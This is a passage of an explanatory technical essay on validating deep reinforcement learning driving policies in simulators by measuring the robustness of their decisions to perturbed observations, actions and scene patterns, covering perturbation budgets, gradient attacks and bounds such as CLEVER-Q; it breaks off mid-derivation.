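# Robustness-based validation of deep reinforcement learning policies in autonomous driving simulators

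## Driving policies, simulators and the argument for validation by robustness

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. In autonomous driving, the trained network serves as a policy, a function that takes in what the car observes, such as camera images or the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and returns the car's next action. Engineers usually train these policies in a simulator because a policy learns by making mistakes, which could cause crashes on a real road.

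The rules that a trained policy follows are not written down, so a tester cannot check them by reading. In robustness-based validation, the tester instead takes a decision the policy has made, slightly alters the observation that led to it, and checks whether the decision changes. If an error of 20 cm in the distance to the car ahead is enough to turn braking into accelerating, the decision is fragile. If it takes an error of 15 m, the decision seems more robust. The smallest alteration that changes the decision measures its robustness, and testers who use this method hope that robust decisions are also safe.

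### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function returns a number $r$ that scores the step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020), stresses that no expert tells the learner how to act. The learner has only the rewards to learn from, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

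A real car rarely has access to the full state. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, therefore distinguish the state from the observation, which is the information the sensors provide about the state. When a tester disturbs an observation, the state does not change. If the car ahead is 30 m away, it remains 30 m away even when the policy receives a different distance.

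Most of what follows turns on the Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, $r_2$ is the reward for the next step, and so on through the $H$ steps of the drive. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways the drive may unfold, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

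An invented example will serve throughout. A car travels at 25 m/s on a motorway. In its lane, 30 m ahead, is a slower car doing 20 m/s, so if neither changes speed the gap closes in six seconds. The policy has five actions: SLOWER and FASTER lower or raise the target speed, LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT change lane, and IDLE leaves everything as it is. The network gives them these Q-values:

| Action | Q-value |
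|---|---|
| SLOWER | 8.0 |
| IDLE | 7.4 |
| LANE_LEFT | 7.1 |
| FASTER | 5.0 |
| LANE_RIGHT | 4.0 |

A value-based policy picks the action with the highest value, so here it chooses SLOWER, whose value is 0.6 higher than that of IDLE. This margin is in units of reward, so it does not show how many metres of error in the measured gap would reverse the order of the two actions.

Q-learning, the classic value-based method, finds such numbers by repeated correction:

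$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose during training the car tries IDLE in the state above, earns a reward of 0.8, and reaches a state whose best Q-value is 8.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for IDLE's Q-value is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 8.0 = 8.0$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to this target, from 7.4 to 7.46. The deep Q-network (DQN) does the same with a neural network in place of a table, so it can estimate values for states it has not encountered. It trains on random samples of stored experience, because successive moments of a drive are too similar to train on in order, and it computes its targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

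Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* that an update changes a DQN policy's behaviour in a state only when it is large enough to give a different action the highest Q-value. Similarly, an error in the observation can shift all five Q-values without changing what the car does. If SLOWER has the highest value, for example, the car will still choose it unless the error raises the value of another action, such as IDLE, above it.

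Policy-based methods train the policy directly, as a network that outputs either an action or a probability for each action. They suit continuous commands such as a steering angle, where there is no short list of Q-values to compare. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far any one update can move the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two kinds of network together: a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that learns to choose commands with high estimated Q-values. It also adds a bonus for varied actions. According to Schott and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2022 that training with such a bonus already solves one class of robust control problems, those in which the environment's dynamics shift within a certain range.

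### Two kinds of test bed

Much of the experimental work uses highway-env, a collection of small driving tasks with simple physics. The *Highway* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains highway-env, gives the defaults for the motorway task: four lanes, 50 other vehicles, and drives of 40 seconds with one decision per second. The reward includes up to 0.4 for speed, rising from 0 at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30 m/s, and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. A collision subtracts 1. The simulator then rescales the sum to between 0 and 1 at each step.

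The policy receives a table rather than images, with one row per nearby vehicle. By default, each row holds five features: whether a vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each direction. With five vehicles, the observation is 25 numbers. The five manoeuvres in the running example are built into the simulator. Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains that they only set a target lane and a target speed, and that ordinary controllers then steer and accelerate the car. An unavailable action, such as LANE_LEFT in the leftmost lane, has the same effect as IDLE. A disturbance can therefore change the policy's decision without changing the car's motion.

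*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) uses this test bed in a typical way. It trains a DQN with the five manoeuvres in undisturbed traffic, then evaluates the trained policy under attack over 100 drives per scenario.

CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator of towns and roads, with weather, pedestrians and traffic lights. It simulates the output of a car's cameras and laser scanners, and a policy can drive by sending continuous steering, throttle and brake commands. A single 800 by 600 colour image contains 1.44 million numbers, compared with 25 in the table above, and this difference in size determines which robustness measurements are practical to compute. The two simulators overlap, since Highway-env also accepts continuous throttle and steering, and a CARLA policy can take a table of vehicles as input instead of images.

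### What average reward hides

Developers commonly judge a trained policy by its average reward over many drives, which can be misleading. Under the highway-env defaults, a cautious policy that spends all 40 seconds in the right-hand lane at 20 m/s receives a reward of 0.73 per second, or 29.3 in total. A reckless policy that holds 30 m/s in the left-hand lane receives 0.93 per second, or 37.3 if it doesn't crash. If it crashes halfway through one drive in twenty, receiving only about 18 on that drive, its average is still 36.4. It would have to crash in roughly two drives out of five before the cautious policy had the higher average. A designer can increase the penalty for collisions, but in any average, common gains can still offset rare losses.

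To measure the effect, Xie and Liu trained four methods to cross an intersection without traffic lights, among four other vehicles moving at constant speed, and tested each on 20,000 drives. The methods were DQN; fitted value iteration, which learns the value of states from a model of the traffic; a variant of the actor-critic method DDPG; and rollout classification policy iteration, which simulates each possible action to the end of the drive before choosing the best. For comparison, they computed a near-optimal solution for every starting position.

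| Method | Mean reward lost against the reference | Collisions in 20,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout classification | 0.55 | 1 |
| DDPG variant | 9.92 | 26 |
| DQN | 18.40 | 79 |
| Fitted value iteration | 20.98 | 20 |

DQN earns a higher average reward than fitted value iteration but collides four times as often. Xie and Liu explain that collisions are so rare that they have little effect on the average. The collisions were avoidable, since the reference solution crossed without one from every starting position. DQN had no collisions in the layout with one conflicting vehicle but collided in about 1% of drives in the layout with four.

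Counting collisions instead of reward helps only if the test includes enough drives. A policy with DQN's collision rate of 0.4% would complete 100 drives without a crash about two times in three. Robustness measurements are attractive because they yield a number for every decision, including the thousands that lead to no accident, whereas a collision count stays at zero until the first crash.

### Testing, verification and validation

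Verification tries to prove that a system has a stated property. In the running example, the property might be that the policy never chooses FASTER when a slower car is less than 30 m ahead in the same lane. According to Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, verification either shows that the property always holds or returns a counterexample. Testing generates only particular cases and judges each with an oracle, a rule that defines the correct outcome. A tester might simulate a thousand approaches to a slower car and use the oracle to flag every collision.

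Validation is broader. It assesses whether the system is fit for its intended use, and it uses both proofs and tests. A policy can satisfy every property its designers specified and still be unfit for a wet motorway at night. Most verification of neural networks also covers only one call of the network at a time, as Mazouni and colleagues note, because the techniques come from image classification. But driving involves a long sequence of calls in which each action changes the next observation.

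*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that the large literature on test methods is fragmented and lacks a unified approach to validation, and asks what this work shows about the safety of existing systems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025), which uses CARLA, calls for both statistics over long stretches of normal driving and close study of rare critical situations to identify the risks and their causes. Robustness measurements fall somewhere between these two kinds of evidence, since a tester can take them in ordinary traffic but hopes to learn about the dangerous cases.

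### Where the approach came from

The technique began with image classifiers, when researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and searching for the smallest change that flips the label became a standard way to measure a classifier's fragility. Schott and colleagues recount that Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that DQN policies are vulnerable to the same attack, and that Huang and colleagues soon supported the finding. A similar change to a driving policy's input could make it accelerate instead of brake.

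In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning for Robot Navigation*, Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug (2021) used adversarial attacks to validate a neural network that guides a robot through a labyrinth. They were concerned more with ordinary sensor error than with malice, since disturbed measurements in an uncertain environment may make the robot turn the wrong way. Their proposed pipeline slightly distorts the network's inputs with adversarial attacks and studies its behavior, then retrains it on distorted inputs (adversarial training) and tests its robustness again. They ran the experiments on a public robotics dataset.

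Both men worked at IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute near Paris. Its EPI project, a larger programme on the same problem, started in 2019 to evaluate the performance of AI-based decision systems. The four industrial partners were the Airbus company Apsys, the engineering firm Expleo, the carmaker PSA (now part of Stellantis) and the shipbuilder Naval Group. IRT SystemX's press release *Mobilité et Transport autonome* (2019) announced a three-year effort to build a shared evaluation method, with one trial on the road and one at sea. The institute's director of strategy hoped the method would become the French standard for certifying such systems within a few years. The plan was to train the networks on simulated data and test them on real data, keeping the two strictly separate.

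The project produced a demonstrator, Robust AI, which combines simulation with formal methods to assess driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. Patrick Boutard, who led work on AI trust and safety at Stellantis, described good practical results in an interview in IRT SystemX's *Digital transformation notebooks #2* (2022). The partners had made learning more robust by coupling attacks with training, and had obtained a set of safety indicators and a simulation environment. On the theoretical side, he conceded that "formal verification is still an open question".

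The partners also filed a patent on a method for evaluating policies trained by reinforcement learning, according to IRT SystemX's *EPI project* (2023). The method builds driving scenarios around the requirements of SOTIF, a safety standard for hazards that arise from a function's limits rather than from a malfunction. The announcement presents the fact that the method needs no field data as an advantage, because such data hardly exists. This is far from the 2019 plan, and without field data the method has no internal check on whether the simulator resembles real roads.

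### The argument in four premises

A robustness score is a fact about a network's response to altered inputs. To get from there to a judgement about a car, a validator has to assume four things:

1. The perturbations in the test resemble the errors that the car will meet in use.
2. The measurement is accurate, so that the reported robustness is close to the true one.
3. Robustness tracks safety: decisions that are hard to change tend to be safe, and unsafe decisions tend to be easy to change.
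4. Results in the simulator hold on the road.

If all four premises hold, robust decisions in the simulator give some reason to trust the policy on the road. Any one premise can fail even if the other three hold.

In the running example, suppose a tester reports that no error of up to 3 m in the measured gap changes the decision SLOWER. If the car's radar is usually right to within half a metre but sometimes fails to detect the car ahead, the tester has covered the wrong error. The report may also be false. If it rests on a search that tried many altered observations and found none that changed the decision, a better search might find one with an error of only 1 m. A mathematical proof that no such observation exists could in principle rule this out, which is why Boutard's admission matters. The other three premises are claims about the world, so they need evidence from outside the network.

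The link between robustness and safety is the least obvious of the four. A badly trained policy might give FASTER a Q-value of 9.5 in the same state and every other action less than 3. Changing its decision might then take a very large disturbance, so the policy would score as highly robust even though it would drive into the car in front. A policy can also get a low score without being dangerous, if the slightest disturbance makes it switch between SLOWER and LANE_LEFT when either would be safe. Experiments are needed to find out how common such cases are. If highway-env was the test bed, even a policy that passes on all these counts has been tested only in well-behaved traffic, with 25 clean numbers as input.

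How closely the premises must hold depends on what the validator uses the robustness scores for. If the scores only determine which of ten thousand simulated decisions an engineer looks at first, a loose connection between score and danger is tolerable, since the engineer will catch the false alarms. Certification, the EPI partners' aim, requires all four premises to hold closely, because a dangerous decision with a high score would go unexamined.

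## What counts as a perturbation, and how large it may be

Anyone testing a driving policy for robustness has to choose what to disturb and by how much. These choices determine which real errors the test represents, and so whether the first premise holds.

### What a tester can disturb

Most tests disturb the observation. In the running example, the gap to the car ahead is 30 m and shrinks by 5 m every second. A faulty observation can misstate it in several ways:

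- Noise scatters the readings around the truth, so the gap might read 29.6 m now and 25.3 m a second later.
- Bias shifts every reading in the same direction, for instance 2 m too long because the radar sits slightly askew.
- Occlusion hides the car ahead, perhaps behind spray or dirt on the sensor. If no other vehicle takes its place in the table, highway-env fills the row with zeros, as Farama Foundation's *Observations* explains.
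- Delay delivers an old reading. With one decision per second, a delay of one step means that the policy receives the gap of a second ago, 35 m.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a set of tools from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. One tool matches each distortion of a camera image to a physical cause: Gaussian noise to electrical interference, Poisson noise to heat, blur to a vibrating or badly focused camera, and missing pixels or lines to a failing sensor.

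A tester can also leave the observation unchanged and alter the action after the policy has chosen it. Schott and colleagues give the example of a car that decides to steer at an angle $\alpha$ but actually steers at a slightly different one. Changes to the vehicle's dynamics, such as worn brakes or a slippery road, change the effect of the same command. The tester can also change the behaviour of other traffic, for instance by speeding up a car in the next lane just after the policy has decided to move there.

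Observations and actions are lists of numbers, so a tester can edit them without modifying the simulator. Changing the grip of the road or the speed of another car requires a simulator with controls for them. A false reading matters only if it changes the decision at that step, whereas if the car ahead really brakes, every later state is different, whatever the policy decides. Decision robustness, the size of the smallest change that flips a decision, therefore applies to observation perturbations. The effects of the other perturbations appear only over a stretch of driving.

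### Norms and budgets

Write the observation as a list of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the perturbation as a list $\delta$ of the same length, so that the policy receives $x + \delta$. A norm turns $\delta$ into a single size. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change it makes to any single number. A test with perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ allows every perturbation with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$.

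The same $\varepsilon$ allows much larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. With 25 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an ℓ∞ budget lets every input change by 0.05, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 in one input, or 0.01 in each of the 25. The maximum ℓ2 lengths differ by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, which is 5 here and 1,200 for an 800 by 600 colour image.

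Some tests also limit how often perturbations occur. *Less is More* (2024) criticises earlier attacks on driving policies for disturbing every step of a drive, which makes them easier to detect. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) limits its attacker to a fixed number of perturbations per drive, arguing that real disturbances are infrequent. This fits a brief radar dropout but not a misaligned sensor, whose error is constant.

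### Random noise and worst-case search

Within a budget, a tester can draw perturbations at random or search for the one that does the most damage. The two methods can give very different results even with only two inputs. In the running example, the Q-value of SLOWER is 0.6 above that of IDLE. Suppose this margin falls by 0.09 for every metre added to the measured gap and by 0.25 for every metre per second added to the measured speed of the car ahead, and that nothing else in the table affects it. An error of 5 m then lowers the margin by 0.45, and an error of 1 m/s by 0.25. Neither error alone changes the decision, but together they lower the margin by 0.70, and the car stops braking. If both errors vary at random within these limits, they reverse the decision only about once in 90 draws, because both must be near their worst values at the same time.

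The standard way to find the bad combination is to use the network's gradient, which lists how steeply some quantity rises with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's output for the observation $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its original decision. In the example, $\mathcal{L}$ could be the negative of the margin. FGSM then shifts by the full $\varepsilon$ every input that affects the margin, in the direction that reduces the margin.

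One step is enough if the margin changes in a straight line. In a real network the slope at 30 m may be a poor guide to the slope at 34 m, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\eta$ and measures the gradient again after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big[x^k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\pi(\cdot \mid x^k))\big)\Big], \qquad x^0 = x$$

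$\mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon$ returns the result to the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under ℓ∞, it clips each input to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and PGD takes tens to hundreds. Both attacks need the network's weights. A tester without them has to estimate the gradient or search by trial, typically with hundreds or thousands of queries per observation.

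*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks that suit policies that output a steering angle, where there is no competing action to make more likely. The first searches for the observation that changes the command as much as possible. The gradient of that change is zero at the unperturbed observation, so the search needs a small random perturbation to begin. The second searches for the observation that leads to the command with the lowest Q-value, as estimated by a critic. Zhang and colleagues found that this attack works better if the Q-value is estimated for the true state instead of the perturbed one, which makes sense because the car is still in the true state.

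They also compared random noise with worst-case search at the same ℓ∞ budget. The policies, trained with PPO, controlled simulated walking robots, and the figures are average rewards over 50 runs:

| Robot | $\varepsilon$ | No perturbation | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

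Random noise barely changes the reward, and the Humanoid scores a little higher with it. The strongest attack removes about four fifths of the reward. With image inputs, a DQN that had won every point of Pong lost every point under a ten-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

Worst-case perturbations do more damage than random ones partly because random errors in many inputs largely cancel out, whereas a search makes them all push the same way. If every input matters equally and the margin changes linearly with the inputs, the worst case moves the margin $\sqrt{3n}$ times as far as a typical random draw, or about 9 times as far for 25 inputs and about 2,000 times for the colour image. A policy may therefore pass a test with random noise and still be very easy to attack, or fail under PGD and still cope well with electrical noise in a camera. Real errors can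 fall anywhere between random noise and the worst case, because bias and delay push many readings in the same direction for many steps.

### From ε to metres

Simulators rescale observations before passing them to the policy, so expressing a perturbation budget in physical units requires undoing the scaling. The running example uses the scale from one example in the Farama Foundation's documentation, where one input unit stands for 100 m of distance or 20 m/s of speed. A gap of 30 m becomes 0.30, and a budget of 0.05 lets the perturbed value range from 25 to 35 m.

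These ranges are a setting. In highway-env's source code, Farama Foundation derives different ones from the vehicle's top speed and the width of the road if the user sets none. On a road with four lanes of 4 m and a top speed of 40 m/s, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ then means something else:

| Input | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on the documentation's scale | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on the code's default scale |
|---|---|---|
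| Position along the road | 5 m | 10 m |
| Position across the road | 5 m | 0.8 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |

Two studies could both report robustness at 0.05 in highway-env but have tested quite different errors. On the documentation's scale, 0.05 allows a lateral position error of 5 m, which is more than a lane's width, so the car ahead can appear to be in another lane. The policy would then be right to stop braking, based on the observation it receives. On the default scale, the car ahead still appears in or near its lane, but its observed speed can be wrong by 4 m/s, which is most of the 5 m/s at which the gap is closing.

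Using a single $\varepsilon$ for all inputs can also produce observations that could not occur on a real road. The table's first column records whether a vehicle is present, as 1 or 0, and a budget of 0.05 can change a 1 to 0.95 or a 0 to 0.05. Users can add each vehicle's heading as a cosine and a sine, whose squares must sum to 1. A car driving straight along the road has the values 1 and 0, and a perturbation can change these to 0.95 and 0.05, which do not correspond to any angle. Readings can also be inconsistent over time. If an attacker changes the gap readings to 35 m now and 20 m a second later, when the true gaps are 30 m and 25 m, the car ahead appears to approach at 15 m/s while its speed reading is still 5 or 6 m/s. A network may respond strangely to such inputs, but they are unlikely to come from a working sensor, and even a simple plausibility check could catch them.

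One remedy is to give each input its own budget, $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_i$, set from the sensor's measured error. Suppose the radar in the running example is accurate to within 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s. The budgets are then 0.005 for distance and 0.01 for speed, and the worst combination lowers the margin between SLOWER and IDLE by 0.095. This reduction is well short of what would change the decision, whereas a budget of 0.05 was enough to change it for the same policy and state.

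Separate budgets don't prevent impossible combinations, so a tester also needs to keep the perturbed inputs physically consistent. The tester should perturb the heading angle and recompute its cosine and sine. Presence should stay at 0 or 1, and a missed vehicle is better tested separately, by deleting the whole row. Over several steps, the perturbed positions should agree with the perturbed speeds. These restrictions make the search harder to program, since clipping each input is no longer enough, but they ensure that every failure it finds is on an input that could occur.

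### Delayed inputs

Another way to keep inputs plausible is to reuse real ones. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) attack driving policies in CARLA only by delaying their inputs. The policies receive a front camera image and a short list of numbers with the car's speed and planned route. The attack replaces either the image or the list with the version from ten steps earlier and leaves the other current, so both are genuine readings but from different moments.

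Something like this could happen in a real car, where software pairs messages from different sensors by their timestamps. Xiong and Chang point out that the software doesn't check the contents, so it will accept an old image with a recent timestamp.

A second network, trained with PPO for 800,000 steps, decides when to attack and whether to delay the image or the numbers. It receives the current observation, the action the policy would take without interference, and the number of attacks it has left. Its only reward comes from collisions. It can attack at most 30 times in a drive of at most 50 steps. Xiong and Chang compared it with delays at random moments and with a PGD attacker that also learned when to strike. The policies under attack were PPO, SAC and their own version of DARRL, a method that its creators designed to withstand worst-case errors in observations. Each was tested on 250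 drives in dense traffic, with these collision rates:

| Condition | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Random delay of one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Random delay of both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Delay with learned timing | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

For PPO, well-timed delay causes more than twice the collision rate of the strongest baseline, with fewer attacks per drive (24 against 29). DARRL, by contrast, collides far more often under PGD than under delay. For SAC, the two differ by three or four collisions in 250 drives, which could easily be chance. Robustness to one type of perturbation evidently doesn't carry over to another. Even the ranking of the policies depends on the attack, since PPO is the worst of the three under delay but ties with SAC for the best under PGD.

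The result for DARRL is odd, since PGD is the kind of attack it should resist best. Xiong and Chang write that they trained every policy on clean observations, so their version may lack much of the original's hardening. It is also hard to say whether delay is generally a stronger attack than PGD, because they report neither the $\varepsilon$ for PGD nor the length of a step in seconds. A larger $\varepsilon$ would presumably cause more collisions.

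In the same test, a driving policy built on a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) collided in 2% of drives without an attack, in at most 2% under random delay or PGD, and in 62% under well-timed delay of its camera images. The gap between random and well-timed delay is wider than for any of the other policies.

A fixed $\varepsilon$ describes delay badly, because the error depends on how fast the scene is changing. Xiong and Chang make this precise with a bound. If a policy's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its input, a delay of $k$ steps in one input changes the action by at most

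$$L \cdot d\big(o_{t-k},\, o_t\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the old reading and the current one. In the running example, a delay of one second makes the gap wrong by 5 m, exactly the 0.05 of the earlier budget. If the car ahead were standing still, the same delay would make it wrong by 25 m. The error is largest when the cars are closing fastest, which is also when the policy has the least time to recover.

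### Perturbed actions

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, left the observations intact and disturbed the steering. In CARLA, a car travelling at 16 m/s had to overtake six others moving at 6 m/s. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the steering command is a blend of the previous command and the policy's new adjustment $u_t$, and the attacker adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the adjustment:

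$$a_t = 0.1\,(u_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can alter the command by up to 10% of its full range per step. The blend carries each change forward, so if the attacker keeps pushing the same way and the policy doesn't respond, the command is off by 65% of the range after one second. In practice the policy responds, so the attacker has to outpace its corrections.

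The attacker, again a trained network, learned to push only while the two cars were nearly side by side. Over 30 test drives at $\varepsilon = 1$, it cut the average reward of a SAC policy that drove from camera images by 84%, from 346 to 55. The damage was not proportional to the budget. It was much smaller at 0.25 than at 0.75, and Wu and colleagues infer a tolerance threshold near 0.5. Testing only at 0.25 would have made the policy seem safe.

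An earlier experiment shows how much the set of available actions affects measured robustness. In their 2024 poster *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He and Mori tested a simple Q-learning driver in a racing simulator. Errors of 0.1 and 0.3 in its sensor readings had almost no effect. But when they moved its steering to the neighbouring setting at vulnerable moments, the attack succeeded in about 60% or 78% of runs, depending on how readily it was triggered. The driver had only five steering settings, so small sensor errors rarely changed which one it chose. Its robustness to sensor error therefore came largely from coarse steering, and is little evidence of whether the steering it chose was good.

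### Patterns placed in the scene

An attacker outside the car can't edit its observations but can put something in front of its camera. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), using CarRacing, a simple game with a top-down view. They fixed a grey rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels to the ground beside the track and used gradients to design a pattern for it. The pattern had to work for 25 steps in a row as the car moved past, so they trained a model of the game to predict how each action would change the next image. The finished pattern steered the car to a place they had chosen in advance. Random patterns in the same rectangle had little effect.

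They allowed perturbations of up to $\varepsilon = 0.9$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly a limit. The size and position of the rectangle constrained the attack instead. Limiting size and position is more natural for a physical object than a small $\varepsilon$, since a billboard can be any colour but can't cover the whole road.

More recent work suggests that such attacks are harder against a complete driving system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) placed patterns in CARLA scenes to mislead the steering of several driving agents, and at first every pattern failed. Some agents combine the network with fixed rules and conventional controllers that can override it. With two of these agents, the car stayed in its lane even when the experimenters replaced the network's steering output with a constant left turn, which would count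 as a failure in a test of the policy alone.

### Where the budgets come from

The first premise requires that perturbations resemble the errors a car will encounter. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their theory by defining the permitted perturbations as a set of neighbouring states, which could, for example, reflect a sensor's known error. In their experiments, they define the set by an ℓ∞ budget on rescaled inputs, which they fix separately for each task, from 0.05 for one robot to 1.5 for another. The image budget of 1/255 has a physical meaning, since it is the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary digital image can store, but a camera's errors can be far larger in rain or low sun.

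Most driving studies do not derive the size of their perturbations from measured data. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses round numbers, 0.1 for its worst-case attack and 0.05 for random noise. Xiong and Chang also use round numbers, ten steps and 30 attacks, although the delayed readings themselves are real. Wu and colleagues relate the perturbation more closely to the hardware by defining $\varepsilon$ as a share of the steering adjustment and discussing how large a disturbance could be before a fault detector noticed it. However, they vary $\varepsilon$ to find the policy's limit and do not derive it from recorded steering faults. Awadid and Robert name the physical cause of each distortion, but the engineer must supply both the intensity of the perturbation and the maximum tolerable deviation at that intensity.

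To supply it, someone has to drive with the sensor, compare its readings with a more accurate reference, and record how large the errors are, how long they last and which occur together. The EPI partners' method was meant to avoid the need for such field data.

A conventional budget can still be useful if it is larger than the real error. If no perturbation of up to 5 m changes the decision SLOWER, then no half-metre radar error will change it either, even if the 5 m was chosen arbitrarily. But a decision that changes under a 5 m perturbation may still be stable under a half-metre one. No small budget covers a radar that misses the car ahead altogether. That error changes the presence entry from 1 to 0, which is 20 times a budget of 0.05, and a budget large enough to include it would also allow the gap to take any value from zero to the end of the scale.

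## How the robustness of a single decision is measured

A test with a fixed budget gives a yes or a no: either some perturbation within the budget changes the decision or none does. To compare decisions, a tester needs a number for each one, and the usual choice is decision robustness. For an observation $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\rho(x) = \min\{\, \|\delta\| : \pi(x+\delta) \neq \pi(x) \,\}$$

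In the running example, SLOWER leads IDLE by 0.6. An error in the gap shrinks this lead by 9 per input unit (100 m), and an error in the other car's speed shrinks it by 5 per input unit (20 m/s). Under the ℓ∞ norm both errors can grow together, so the lead shrinks by 14 per unit and vanishes at 0.6/14 = 0.043, which is an error of 4.3 m combined with one of 0.86 m/s. This is the decision robustness if no other action overtakes SLOWER at a smaller error. Under the ℓ2 norm it is 0.058, so readers need to know the norm to interpret a robustness figure.

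A real network is nonlinear, so testers cannot calculate its decision robustness from two slopes. They usually have to use an upper and a lower bound instead.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

Suppose PGD finds a perturbation of size 0.08 that changes the decision from SLOWER to IDLE. The smallest such perturbation can't be larger than 0.08, so every successful attack gives an upper bound on decision robustness. The tester can repeat the attack with smaller budgets to lower the bound. A lower bound needs a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the decision. If that size is 0.03, the decision robustness lies between 0.03 and 0.08.

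If PGD succeeds at 0.08 and fails at 0.06, the decision's true robustness may still be 0.031. PGD follows the local slope of the network, so it can miss a damaging input that lies in another direction. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the decision is robust to perturbations of that size. A tester who reports the size of the smallest successful attack as the robustness may overestimate it but cannot underestimate it.

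A random-noise test that never changes the decision is slightly more informative, but it only limits how often that noise is likely to change the decision. If 1,000 independent draws leave the decision unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 draws from the same noise would change it. The test does not show how small a harmful perturbation could be.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) classifies the answers that verification algorithms for neural networks return. Some algorithms compute the smallest perturbation that breaks a property. If the property is "the action stays the same", the size of that perturbation is the decision's robustness. Other algorithms return a counterexample, which gives an upper bound on robustness, or the set of all outputs that the network can reach from the inputs permitted by a perturbation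 budget. If every output in that set leads to the same action, the budget is a lower bound on robustness.

### CLEVER-Q: the gap divided by its steepest slope

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, estimate a decision's robustness from the gap between the chosen action's Q-value and each alternative's, and the maximum rate at which that gap can shrink as the observation changes. They call the score CLEVER-Q, after CLEVER, an earlier score for image classifiers.

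Let $a^*$ be the chosen action and $a$ a rival, and write the gap between them as $g_a(x) = Q(x,a^*) - Q(x,a)$. Assume that within some distance $R$ of $x$ the gap changes by at most $L_a$ for each unit of perturbation. $L_a$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap. Then

$$g_a(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g_a(x) - L_a\,\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $g_a(x)/L_a$, and while it is positive the rival cannot overtake. The decision is safe from every rival up to the smallest of these ratios:

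$$\beta = \min_{a \neq a^*} \frac{g_a(x)}{L_a}$$

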